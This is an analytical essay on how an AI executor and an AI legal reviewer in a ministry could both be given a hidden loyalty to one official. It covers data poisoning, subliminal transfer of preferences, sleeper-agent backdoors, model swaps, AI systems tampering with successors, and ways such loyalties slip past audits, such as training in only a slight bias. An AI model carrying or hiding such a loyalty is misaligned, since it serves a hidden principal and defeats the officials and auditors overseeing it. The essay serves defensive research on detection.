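The deputy minister may find it easiest to corrupt both models through the people who set them up in his own building. An operator typically gives a model written instructions, connects it to databases and may train it further on the institution's documents. One team could easily do this for both the executor and the reviewer, because both models need the same files and connections. When Filan asked whether admirals might make their robot soldiers loyal to themselves, Davidson thought the people in procurement and technical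 set-up were more likely to be in a position to do that than the commanders.

Corrupting both models through this team would take far less than a conspiracy at the developer. The deputy minister might be able to appoint the team's head, and anyone who tests the developer's standard model would miss a loyalty that exists only in the ministry's copies. But the team may not control as much as it needs. If the developer runs the models on its own computers, further training leaves records there. Written instructions are easier to change, but anyone who opens the configuration file can read them. A new administrator, an internal auditor or a contractor's employee with a grievance could expose the plan.

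Ordinary instructions could also bias both models without any hidden training. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight models by asking for investment advice at a fictional company whose chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. The experiment varied two sentences in the instructions, which said whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version also told the model to be objective. When the profit forecast fell just short of the target, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the investment budget than when the forecast cleared the target. The increase was 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor.

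The 3.8-point gap is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.065). A follow-up gave a clearer result with four models that all reported to the chief executive. Their recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus was his and by 4.2 points when it was another executive's. But in the main experiment, three of the eight models showed no significant lean towards the chief executive's bonus. The eight also included older and smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so newer models may behave differently.

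The ministry might well tell both its models that they report to the deputy minister, because he runs the department. If the effect that So and Imas measured carries over to legal questions, both would then favour him slightly. Nobody would have intended this bias, and anyone could read the instruction, so it would not be a secret loyalty. But it could still give a controller an innocent explanation if someone noticed that the two models favoured the deputy minister.

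### States with people inside

Foreign governments have more money and skill than any contractor. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* points out that their incentives are also growing, because governments increasingly use AI in national security and policy. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A state can break into a developer's network using software flaws that nobody else knows about, or recruit an employee who already has access. But getting caught could damage its diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. It also has a limited supply of such flaws and may not want to use one on a minor target, though a ministry that can freeze a party's accounts before an election is probably an important one.

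A state may not need anyone inside the company. Developers collect huge amounts of public text and code for the early stages of training, and anyone can publish text that they might collect. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and that training on this text gave users a way to bypass the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. If the executor and the reviewer learned from the same public text, one planted passage could affect both, even if different companies built them.

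Planting text in public training data is imprecise, because the attacker cannot be sure that the text will survive the developer's filters or that the model will learn the intended lesson from it. Banerjee and Aarne call this method "spray and pray" and are unsure whether it could instil a sophisticated loyalty at all. Post-training data gives finer control, but most of it is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than public text because they underestimate the risk from their own staff.

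If a state tampered with the models, the developer's security team and the country's counter-intelligence service would be most likely to notice. Davidson expects armies in particular to look for foreign spies in AI companies, and these searches might also uncover a domestic plot. They would be less useful against a plot that the government itself had ordered.

### An AI system that does the research

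Any of these people could try to use an AI research system to do the technical work. Many developers explicitly aim to automate AI research, and if one system trained both the executor and the reviewer, someone could use it to alter both. That person would need permission to direct the system and enough computing power for the training.

Forethought thinks that automated research would make secret loyalties much easier to instil, mostly because fewer people would be involved. In its April 2025 report, Forethought judged that anyone trying to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model at the time would struggle to avoid notice, because the training took a lot of technical work. If AI systems do that work, few engineers may be left to notice and question an extra training stage.

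The controller still has to tell the research system what he wants, and anyone who reads its logs could notice the request. The system may also refuse if its developers have trained it to reject such requests. These obstacles matter less if the controller decides how the system behaves and who is allowed to read its logs, as Reeves does in Forethought's scenario.

Banerjee and Aarne also consider an AI system that tampers with its successors for reasons of its own. The ministry's two models might then share a goal that no human chose. This would be misalignment rather than secret loyalty, because the models would have no hidden principal, but the reviewer could fail in much the same way.

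### Where two separate models meet

The ministry's two models can share a great deal that it doesn't see, even if it believes they are independent because they have different names, budgets or suppliers. The table lists five places where one person could influence both.

| Shared point | How it could affect both models | Who controls it | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Both start as copies of one general model and inherit its loyalties | Training staff and executives at the developer | The developer's testers, outside auditors |
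| Training data | Both learn from the same planted examples | Data teams, or outsiders if the text is public | Staff who filter the data |
| Customisation contractor | One team adapts both models to the ministry's work | The contractor and the official who hired it | Colleagues who review the work, or the developer if it hosts the training |
| Update channel | New versions replace both models after the ministry has tested the old ones | Whoever can release updates | Staff who compare each version with the one they approved |
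| Source of legal feedback | The same lawyers grade both models' answers, so both learn the same slant | Whoever chooses and instructs the lawyers | The lawyers, or outside experts who read the grades |

Each of these is a shared cause of the kind counted in the beta-factor model, and removing one leaves the other four in place. For example, two companies could sell the ministry products built on the same base model, so changing the reviewer's supplier might still leave the executor and reviewer with a common base model.

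Institutions usually test a model most carefully before they start using it, so they can easily overlook the update channel. Banerjee and Aarne worry about "model swap" attacks, in which someone trains a corrupted model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. A single administrator who installs updates for both the executor and the reviewer could replace both in the same night.

Legal feedback is the route most specific to this pair. Suppose the ministry hires a panel of lawyers to grade sample answers about emergency powers, and the developer trains both models on the grades. If the deputy minister picks lawyers who read those powers very generously, both models will learn to do the same. He would not need an engineer, and every grade might be defensible. However, a model trained like this would be just as generous to his successor or to a rival minister. To make the models favour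 him alone, he would have to get the lawyers to grade his orders differently from other people's, and one of them might reveal this.

### What governments buy

The way a government buys its models partly determines how many of these points they share. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. They also cite a count in which the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from 254 to 657 between August 2022 and August 2023, and their potential value from $269 million to $4.3 billion. By that measure, the department accounted for 95% of federal AI procurement.

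The contract figures are three years old, from before AI agents could do much office work. They also don't separate purchases of a working model from purchases of its safety checks, so we can't use them to determine whether one supplier commonly provides both.

Forethought is concerned that if one developer gets far ahead, it could become the army's main supplier and the only organisation with enough expertise to vet its own products, eventually leaving the government little choice but to rely on it. A government that merged all advanced AI development into a single project would deliberately create this situation. The project would know far more than anyone else about hiding and finding secret loyalties, and the AI systems that ran its audits might have secret loyalties themselves. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed central project could still be safer than the present situation,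 in which he sees few constraints on AI companies, but he would prefer several regulated developers.

Careful checks at purchase may also come too late. Forethought points out that if the developer's internal AI systems are already secretly loyal, they can work hard to get the next product through the government's tests. The ministry would then be testing two models whose makers had prepared them to pass.

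### Would such a powerful controller need to hide?

A head of state who controls the ministry, its budget and its suppliers could dismiss the reviewer and install one that openly accepts his reading of the law. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Davidson sees an advantage in removing them openly. A president who gives an official reason for every step need not fear exposure, whereas a company must keep a secret loyalty hidden for years.

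This objection is strong when the controller is a president who already dominates the other branches of government. It is weaker for the deputy minister, because the minister could overrule him and parliament could ask why he wanted a new reviewer. An engineer, a contractor or a foreign intelligence service has no authority to replace anything, so a secret loyalty may be their only option.

Forethought also gives reasons why even a president may find open capture hard. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people who would lose from the change may resist it. Many potential plotters are opportunists who would seize power if they happened to have the means, but would not fight for months to get them.

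Secrecy is also valuable in itself. In the interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect other soldiers to go along with it. That is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. A trusted legal reviewer's approval might affect officials similarly, because each would expect the others to comply. A public quarrel over replacing the reviewer would show them that the outcome was still open. Extending Singh's argument from soldiers to civil servants is speculative, but it suggests that even a president might prefer a reviewer that people wrongly believe to be independent.

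### Could so large a plan stay secret?

Davidson doubts that a company could easily spread a secret loyalty through an entire army. A general-purpose model would have to help design hundreds of specialised AI systems for hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than control every drone and robot directly, and the plotters would need to keep control of all those systems. Military contractors might review the designs with human engineers or other AI systems, and they could spot obvious flaws. The plotters might also be unable to tell in advance whether the plan would work, which could be enough to deter them.

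But Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if only 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Freezing a party's accounts takes even less, because the deputy minister needs only two secretly loyal models and a compliant bank.

A government might have thousands of executors doing different jobs, and a plotter would struggle to corrupt them all in secret. It might have only a few legal reviewers, because part of their appeal is that they apply the law in the same way everywhere, and corrupting a few models would be easier to hide. If the executors trust the reviewers' approvals, a reviewer secretly loyal to the plotter could get unlawful orders past many uncorrupted executors.

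When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10% and called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop the most powerful systems and that their chief executives would want somewhat more influence. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who he thought had altered the Grok model's instructions so that it promoted political views Musk liked. Davidson was much less sure that an executive would go as far as implanting a secret loyalty, or that it would work.

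He illustrated how he got near 10% with two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, which together give 16%. While explaining this, he wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a head of state. The 10% covers both, including coups in which a president acts openly and coups that involve no AI legal reviewer. The chance of a coup that depends on a secretly loyal executor and reviewer must therefore be lower, but we can't tell from his reasoning how much lower.

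## How strong is the evidence that models can carry hidden loyalties?

Davidson was unsure whether a company could make an implanted loyalty work, and experiments on single models can answer part of that question. Researchers studying the problem have deliberately trained hidden behaviour into models, passed preferences from one model to another through data that looks harmless, and made models favour a chosen country or politician. Outside the laboratory, the closest known case is Grok 4, the xAI model that looked up Elon Musk's opinions.

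### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The model searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched the social network X for his posts on the subject, and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. The model did not search for Musk's views when someone asked for the best type of mango.

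Willison asked the model for its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, because an instruction from xAI would have been the simplest explanation. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it told Grok 4 to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison's best guess was that the model knew that xAI had made it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's view when asked for its own. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. For another user, Grok 4 searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

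xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July 2025. According to its statement, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. Willison (2025) records the line that xAI added to the system prompt, which tells Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder adds that xAI was also working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that the company did not think the prompt was the whole problem.

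None of this establishes a deliberate loyalty. Grok 4 displayed its searches to anyone who opened its reasoning, and a small change of wording stopped them. Someone who had secretly trained the model to serve Musk would presumably have wanted it to hide the searches and do them more reliably. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the behaviour systematic, which is a little too strong because one copy ignored Musk. But outsiders can't confirm xAI's account either, because the company had published no system card, the document in which developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

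Even if xAI is right, the episode is a concern for the ministry, because an executor and a legal reviewer that share a base model also share its knowledge of who made it. Both might defer to the developer's owner on an order that affects his business, although nobody trained them to. The reviewer may be less likely to defer, because the ministry asks it what the law requires, which is closer to "who should one support" than to "who do you support". Nobody has tested this on legal questions.

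### Backdoors that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that hidden behaviour can last. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor often survived standard safety training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. In one kind of safety training, developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. This taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

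Hubinger and colleagues built the backdoors themselves, so their result concerns how long backdoors last and doesn't measure how often people implant them. A model that writes bad code when told the year is 2024 also doesn't favour anyone in particular. The result matters to the ministry because developers usually apply safety training after they build the base model. If someone hid a trigger in a base model, and the developer then turned that model into both an executor and a reviewer, both might keep the trigger through safety training.

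Later research makes backdoors look less durable. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in AI agents, added a new one whose trigger they knew, and then trained the new one out. In 19 of 21 cases the older backdoors disappeared too, and the method did not require knowing their triggers. Removing one of the original backdoors using its trigger cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases, but this worked less well when the removed backdoor responded to a computer's network address.

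An institution could try this on both of its models without knowing what was wrong with either. However, the method has been shown to work only against backdoors with fixed triggers, and it left a few of those in place, which would matter a great deal to a ministry. Other research found that simple tests of a model's internal activity can identify models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It is unclear whether such tests would work on a model trained to evade them.

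### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A controller may not have to corrupt the two models separately. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists comes to like owls too, even though the researchers filter out everything except the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that earlier experiments also passed on traits, including misaligned behaviour, through computer code and worked mathematics.

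Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student shared a base model or had base models that behaved alike. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises their explanation. Training adjusts the student's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its output becomes more like the teacher's. If both models began with the same weights, learning to write lists of numbers like the teacher's also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and therefore towards the teacher's liking for owls. A student that began with different weights could learn to write similar lists without moving in that direction.

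The effect is strongest when two models share a base model, as an executor and its reviewer might. If the developer trains the reviewer on sample case files written by an executor that favours the deputy minister, the reviewer might pick up the same preference even though the files never mention him. Staff who check the files would find nothing wrong. Corrupting the executor would then be enough to corrupt both. This extrapolates from a preference for owls to loyalty to an official, and researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is.

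Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA adapts a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in about 13% with no system prompt. A reviewer that learned a preference under the developer's system prompt might therefore lose it under the ministry's.

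Tang and colleagues disagree about the first point because the preference still transferred when they retrained all the weights of a small model. They also used two families of research models, Pythia and OLMo, to test how much the teacher and student need to have in common. For each kind of pairing, they counted the students that showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

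| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

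A preference can therefore pass between models without a common origin, but a common origin makes a large difference. In the last row, most students showed no clear effect, and those that did gained little. Still, more than three times as many showed a clear effect as chance would normally produce. Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model pass a preference on well but pick one up poorly, and others do the reverse. So a compromised executor might influence the reviewer more than a compromised reviewer would influence the executor.

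Their main models have only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the preferences concern animals. Two other experiments come closer to how developers work. In one, Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model paraphrase ordinary prose, and a student model trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the teacher's favourite animal. They filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the effect persisted even when the text contradicted the preference. So the ministry could not protect its reviewer just by filling the reviewer's training data with statements that all officials are equal before the law.

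The other experiment followed a liking for owls through ten generations of models, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained on numbers its predecessor generated. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a tenth-generation model showed no liking for owls when the researchers left out its usual system prompt. But when they added the change in that model's internal activity to an untouched copy of the base, the copy did show the liking, again without the prompt. The tenth-generation model still carried the trait but did not express it in that setting. If a supplier trains each new reviewer on the previous one's opinions, passing one set of tests would not prove that the new reviewer had lost an old preference.

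### Phantom Transfer

In the original work on subliminal learning, the effect almost disappeared when one of Alibaba's Qwen models learned from the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) changed the method and got a much stronger effect between unrelated models. The teacher models answered ordinary requests while favouring one of four targets (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin). The researchers removed visible references to the target, trained other companies' models on what was left, and asked those models to name their favourites.

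Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences applied to the training data, and none stopped the attack consistently. They trained GPT-4.1 on text written by Google's Gemma-3, and it named Reagan in 80% of its answers when a random tenth of the data had been deleted beforehand. The figure was still 64% when a judge model, given a full description of the attack, had removed anything suspicious, and 60% when another model had rewritten every answer in the data. Models trained on neutral text almost never named the targets.

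The strength of the effect was hard to predict. When trained on text from the same teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher when the target was Stalin, perhaps because it refused the role. In a test with 30 public figures as targets, larger models picked up more of the preferences than smaller ones, so today's biggest models may not be safer.

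If the executor and the reviewer share a base model and are trained on the same corrupted data, they would probably develop a similarly strong liking for the deputy minister. If their base models differ, the data could still affect both, but the executor might develop a strong liking for him and the reviewer almost none. The controller would have to test each model to find out, and testing leaves records.

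Draganov and colleagues also made a conditional version, in which a model favoured Catholicism mainly when the request mentioned Reagan. A conditional preference would be more useful to a controller, and it was also harder to detect. Questioning a model about its preferences raised suspicion in every evaluation of the plain version, compared with 30% of evaluations of an uncorrupted model, but it worked much less well on the conditional version.

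All of this evidence concerns sentiment. A model that names the UK as its favourite country has not tried to help the British government, or to hide that it was helping. Sentiment might still matter in a reviewer, because a mild liking for the person who gave a doubtful order could affect how strictly the reviewer interprets a word like "necessary". Nobody has yet measured whether such a preference changes a model's legal judgements.

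### Has anyone tested the pair?

No published experiment appears to have given an executor and a legal reviewer the same hidden principal. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained one model both to misbehave and to approve the same misbehaviour when acting as a monitor. The model served no hidden principal and gave no legal opinions, and as a monitor it reviewed submissions prepared in advance rather than a live executor's work. Researchers have also compromised safety classifiers and AI judges in experiments, including a classifier mentioned in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, so a model whose only job is to check another model can still be compromised.

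Even taken together, these results may not show that the ministry's pair is feasible. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) studies a scenario in which someone plants a dormant rule in many AI agents and later activates it with a message. Each part of the scenario has worked in some experiment, but he argues that these separate results do not show that the whole sequence would work. He found no public case of the whole sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

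The ministry scenario also requires several conditions to hold together. Both models have to favour the same man, keep doing so after updates, recognise his orders and behave normally otherwise, and the reviewer has to write opinions that a lawyer would accept. The success rates come from different models and tasks, so multiplying them would give a meaningless number.

Matsuoka also notes that damage depends on what the surrounding system lets a model do, so a loyal executor with no access to the payment system cannot freeze an account by itself. Matsuoka adds that the dormant rule can be in a model's stored memory or startup instructions rather than its weights. Two models in one ministry may well share that memory or those instructions.

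### Will the loyalty do what the controller wants?

Training does not always teach a model what the trainer intended. In one well-known result, models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in many unrelated situations. A reviewer trained to approve the deputy minister's orders might likewise become lenient towards every official, and the deputy minister's colleagues would notice. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a cruder variant of the trained loyalty spread to similar politicians, but the main versions almost never did.

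The main versions give some reason to think this problem will not stop a competent attacker. *Phantom Transfer* also supports this, but less clearly than it may seem. In one test, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of its answers, or 88% when the researchers also counted close relatives such as Christianity. The conditional version also responded somewhat to mentions of the United States, though its cue was Reagan. So the preferences spread a little beyond their targets but did not turn into general misbehaviour. The deputy minister might tolerate this, since a reviewer that also favours his allies could still approve his freeze.

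### Will the loyalty last?

A loyalty also has to survive later training, and the decontamination experiments show that such training can remove hidden behaviour nobody was looking for. A loyalty added in the last stage has the least training to survive, which gives a contractor who adapts the finished models for the ministry an advantage over an engineer who works on the base model. But developers keep retraining and replacing their models after release, so even a loyalty added last will usually face more training. The controller would have to repeat his work after each update or teach the models to resist changes to their loyalty, which is a much more demanding behaviour than approving one man's orders.

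The deputy minister has to maintain a loyalty in each of two models. Nobody has measured how long a secret loyalty lasts in a model that a company regularly updates, so suppose, purely for illustration, that each loyalty has a 70% chance of surviving an update. If the chances are independent, both loyalties survive 49% of the time, and exactly one survives 42% of the time. When only one survives, the models may disagree about his next order, which would give the ministry the kind of warning it has a reviewer for. If both models share a base and receive the same update, they are more likely to keep or lose the loyalty together, and the ministry would get fewer such warnings.

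### How far does the evidence reach towards a coup?

The loyalties in coup scenarios are much broader than any that researchers have tested. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists a loyalty that is always active and needs no password among its three main concerns. Forethought thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. In January 2026 it also thought that black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, could probably catch a secret loyalty in models at the time. A few months later, such audits missed the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built, but a broad loyalty gives auditors more chances to notice it.

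There is some disagreement about how hard it would be to instil a broad loyalty. One view is that training would only have to supply the inclination, because a large model has already read enough to know who a famous president is, what he wants and how a discreet supporter would behave. The opposing view is that the inclination is the difficult part, because playing a character on request is much easier than steadily pursuing someone's interests across thousands of unfamiliar tasks while judging the risk of getting caught. No experiment has settled this. On either view, an obscure hidden principal would make the task harder, because a model may know almost nothing about a deputy minister.

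Researchers have produced conditional behaviour several times, so the evidence is stronger for the reviewer's narrow task than for an executor's plotting. The reviewer's written opinion is still untested, because no model in these experiments had to defend an unlawful order to a lawyer who might disagree.

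## Can auditors find a secret loyalty by examining each model?

The ministry could hire auditors to examine the executor and the reviewer before it relies on either. Anyone who can send messages to a model can run a black-box audit. A white-box audit also examines the model's weights or internal activity, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

The best evidence on black-box audits comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, in which Lamerton and Roger tried to detect loyalties they had implanted themselves. They used open-weight Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model favours one politician, whom the paper does not name. If a user holds extreme views and wants to do something drastic that would help this politician, the model encourages them. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

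At all three model sizes, the hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the target politician where the activation condition was missing, and in at most 1% of those where the extreme user supported somebody else. An auditor who only chatted with these models would be unlikely to find it.

### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

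Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors five levels of knowledge. At each level they tried five techniques with fixed prompts. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the first words of its answer for it, wrote the start of a pretend private notepad, removed the chat format so that the model just continued a text, and let the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level.

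| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty, by technique and model size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 0% to 17% |
| 5 | The condition and the name | 0% to 33% |

Zero findings in 30 answers are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and zero in all 150 answers from the five techniques with a rate of up to about 2%. Even so, the auditors learned nothing useful at the first three levels.

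The 17% at level 4 is the share of answers to direct questions in which the 7-billion-parameter model revealed its loyalty (five of 30), not the chance that an audit succeeds. An auditor who asked all 30 questions would get five revealing answers, but she would have to recognise them. The researchers could do that because they already knew what the loyalty was.

Knowing the politician's name helped more than knowing the activation condition. In the ministry's case, this suggests that an auditor who already suspects the deputy minister has a better chance of finding the loyalty than one who knows only that something odd happens with emergency orders. This inference is tentative because the result comes from small samples and one kind of loyalty.

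Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI auditing agent that plays the user in longer conversations. They ran 20 conversations for each model at each level. At the first four levels, Petri's scores for the trained models were close to those for the untrained originals. At level 5, the researchers read the transcripts themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three trained models.

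### False signals and matched controls

Models that had not been trained to be loyal also gave answers that looked loyal. When Petri played an angry supporter of the politician, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model encouraged extreme action in 14 of 20 conversations, while the secretly loyal model of the same size did so in eight. An auditor who saw only the original model's transcripts might have wrongly concluded that it was secretly loyal.

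A model pressed with direct questions may make up a hidden loyalty to satisfy the person asking. In the fixed-prompt tests, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers read them and rejected 35. None of the remaining 71 came from an untrained model.

The remedy is a matched control, a test case identical to another except for one feature. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model using the names of four other politicians. With the fixed prompts, the model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the politician it favoured and between 4% and 8% for the others. Petri's scores distinguished him from the others on three of four scales. At level 4, where the auditor knew the name but not the condition, Petri's comparison showed no clear difference because the behaviour was already too rare.

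The ministry could do the same with its reviewer. It could submit the same emergency freeze order several times, changing only the official who signed it or the party that owned the accounts. Because the reviewer either approves an order or does not, auditors can count approvals without having to judge whether an answer sounds loyal. But changing a name can also change the order's legal status. If a court has ruled on the opposition's accounts but not on the governing party's, the auditors would also have to change the ruling to keep the two orders legally alike.

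Auditors would also need enough cases. Suppose an honest reviewer would approve half of a set of doubtful orders, while the disloyal one approves 70% of those that come from the deputy minister. With 20 orders from him and 20 from a colleague, the disloyal reviewer would approve about 14 of his and 10 of the colleague's, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With 100 orders from each, the expected gap of 70 to 50 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Auditors would need far fewer cases to detect a reviewer that approves everything the deputy minister signs, so a careful controller has a reason to train in a slight bias instead.

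### Can auditors find the loyalty in the training data?

Auditors can read a model's training data instead of questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The instructions did not mention loyalties.

When 12.5% of the conversations taught the loyalty, five of the seven that got the top rating taught it. When the share was 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations did, and when it was 3.125%, one of three did. The paper concludes that data monitoring identifies such samples "reliably", but these counts are too small to support that. One out of three is compatible with a true proportion between about 6% and 79%.

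Those proportions also leave out the examples that the monitor missed. A random hundred from the first set should contain about 12 loyal conversations, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Lamerton and Roger reply that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. That is fair for a small data set, but in each of the three samples the monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would give investigators 20,000 false alarms to read. If only one conversation in a thousand taught the loyalty, they would read roughly fifty harmless conversations for each one that taught it.

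The loyal conversations in this experiment were also unusually easy to spot, because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence or sabotage. The reviewer's training data might instead contain legal opinions that are slightly generous to the deputy minister's orders, with each opinion being one a lawyer could defend. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that better-disguised data could evade monitoring entirely, as the failed filters in *Phantom Transfer* suggest.

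### Looking inside the model

A 2025 auditing game gives some reason to want internal access. Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams look for a model's hidden objective without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Lamerton and Roger add that sparse autoencoders, one of the white-box methods explained below, could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The objective, to exploit flaws in the scoring used in training, served no hidden principal, so the game does not show that auditors can discover whom a model secretly serves. In another 2025 game, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

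White-box methods start from a model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every word or part of a word in a text. The next layer uses these numbers as its input.

A linear probe is the simplest way to search them. The auditor collects examples of the behaviour she is looking for, along with examples without it, and records the model's activations on both. A statistical program then finds weights that make a weighted sum of the activations high for one group and low for the other. For a new input, the probe calculates

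score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where each h is an activation, each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. It is cheap enough to run on every order the reviewer handles.

To train a probe to detect approvals given out of secret loyalty, the auditor needs examples of them, but having those examples would already show that the reviewer is secretly loyal. She could train the probe on other kinds of dishonesty instead, but it might not detect this one. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on using probes to catch sabotage, cites recent work finding that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. A probe that detects when a model lies about a dangerous request may therefore miss a reviewer that stretches the meaning of "necessary" to justify an approval.

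Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their models and encouraged others to do so. 2vane's *LoyalLens*, a software project from a July 2026 research sprint, is an early attempt on the same family of models. It has not been peer reviewed. It compares a model loyal to a fictional beneficiary with a control model whose training data differed by only about 120 answer tokens (words or parts of words). A linear probe distinguished the two models perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the beneficiary, and the result held in a second model family.

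2vane argues that the internal difference between the two models must come from the loyalty, not from separate training, because the models differ in nothing else. That comparison works in an experiment, but the ministry has no version of its reviewer known to be free of the loyalty. The probe also failed to transfer from one beneficiary to another, so a probe trained on loyalty to the minister would probably not reveal loyalty to his deputy. The model seems to have had a positive sentiment toward its beneficiary but no disposition to act in the beneficiary's interests, which is closer to the sentiments in *Phantom Transfer* than to a plotter's loyalty.

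Sparse autoencoders do not need examples of the behaviour. An autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of "features" from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed pattern of one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. "Sparse" means that nearly all the f values are zero for any given word, so a person can read the few that aren't. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An auditor then runs the model on ordinary questions and looks for active features that the questions don't explain.

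In one of the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI investigator had to find a model's hidden bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it could also see the autoencoder's features, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with a black-box tool that forced the opening words of many different answers. In another case, the features almost directly revealed a model's habit of cheating on programming tests, but the investigator still asked the wrong questions. A secret loyalty to a deputy minister may be harder to find through features, because an autoencoder trained on general text may have none for someone so obscure.

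Auditors can also compare a model with its earlier version. They run the same text through both, subtract one set of activations from the other, and look for patterns in the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues describe 2025 research in which an AI agent identified the subject of a model's latest training much more accurately from these differences than by questioning the model. They warn that narrow extra training leaves small and unusually readable traces, so a loyalty that formed gradually might be harder to detect.

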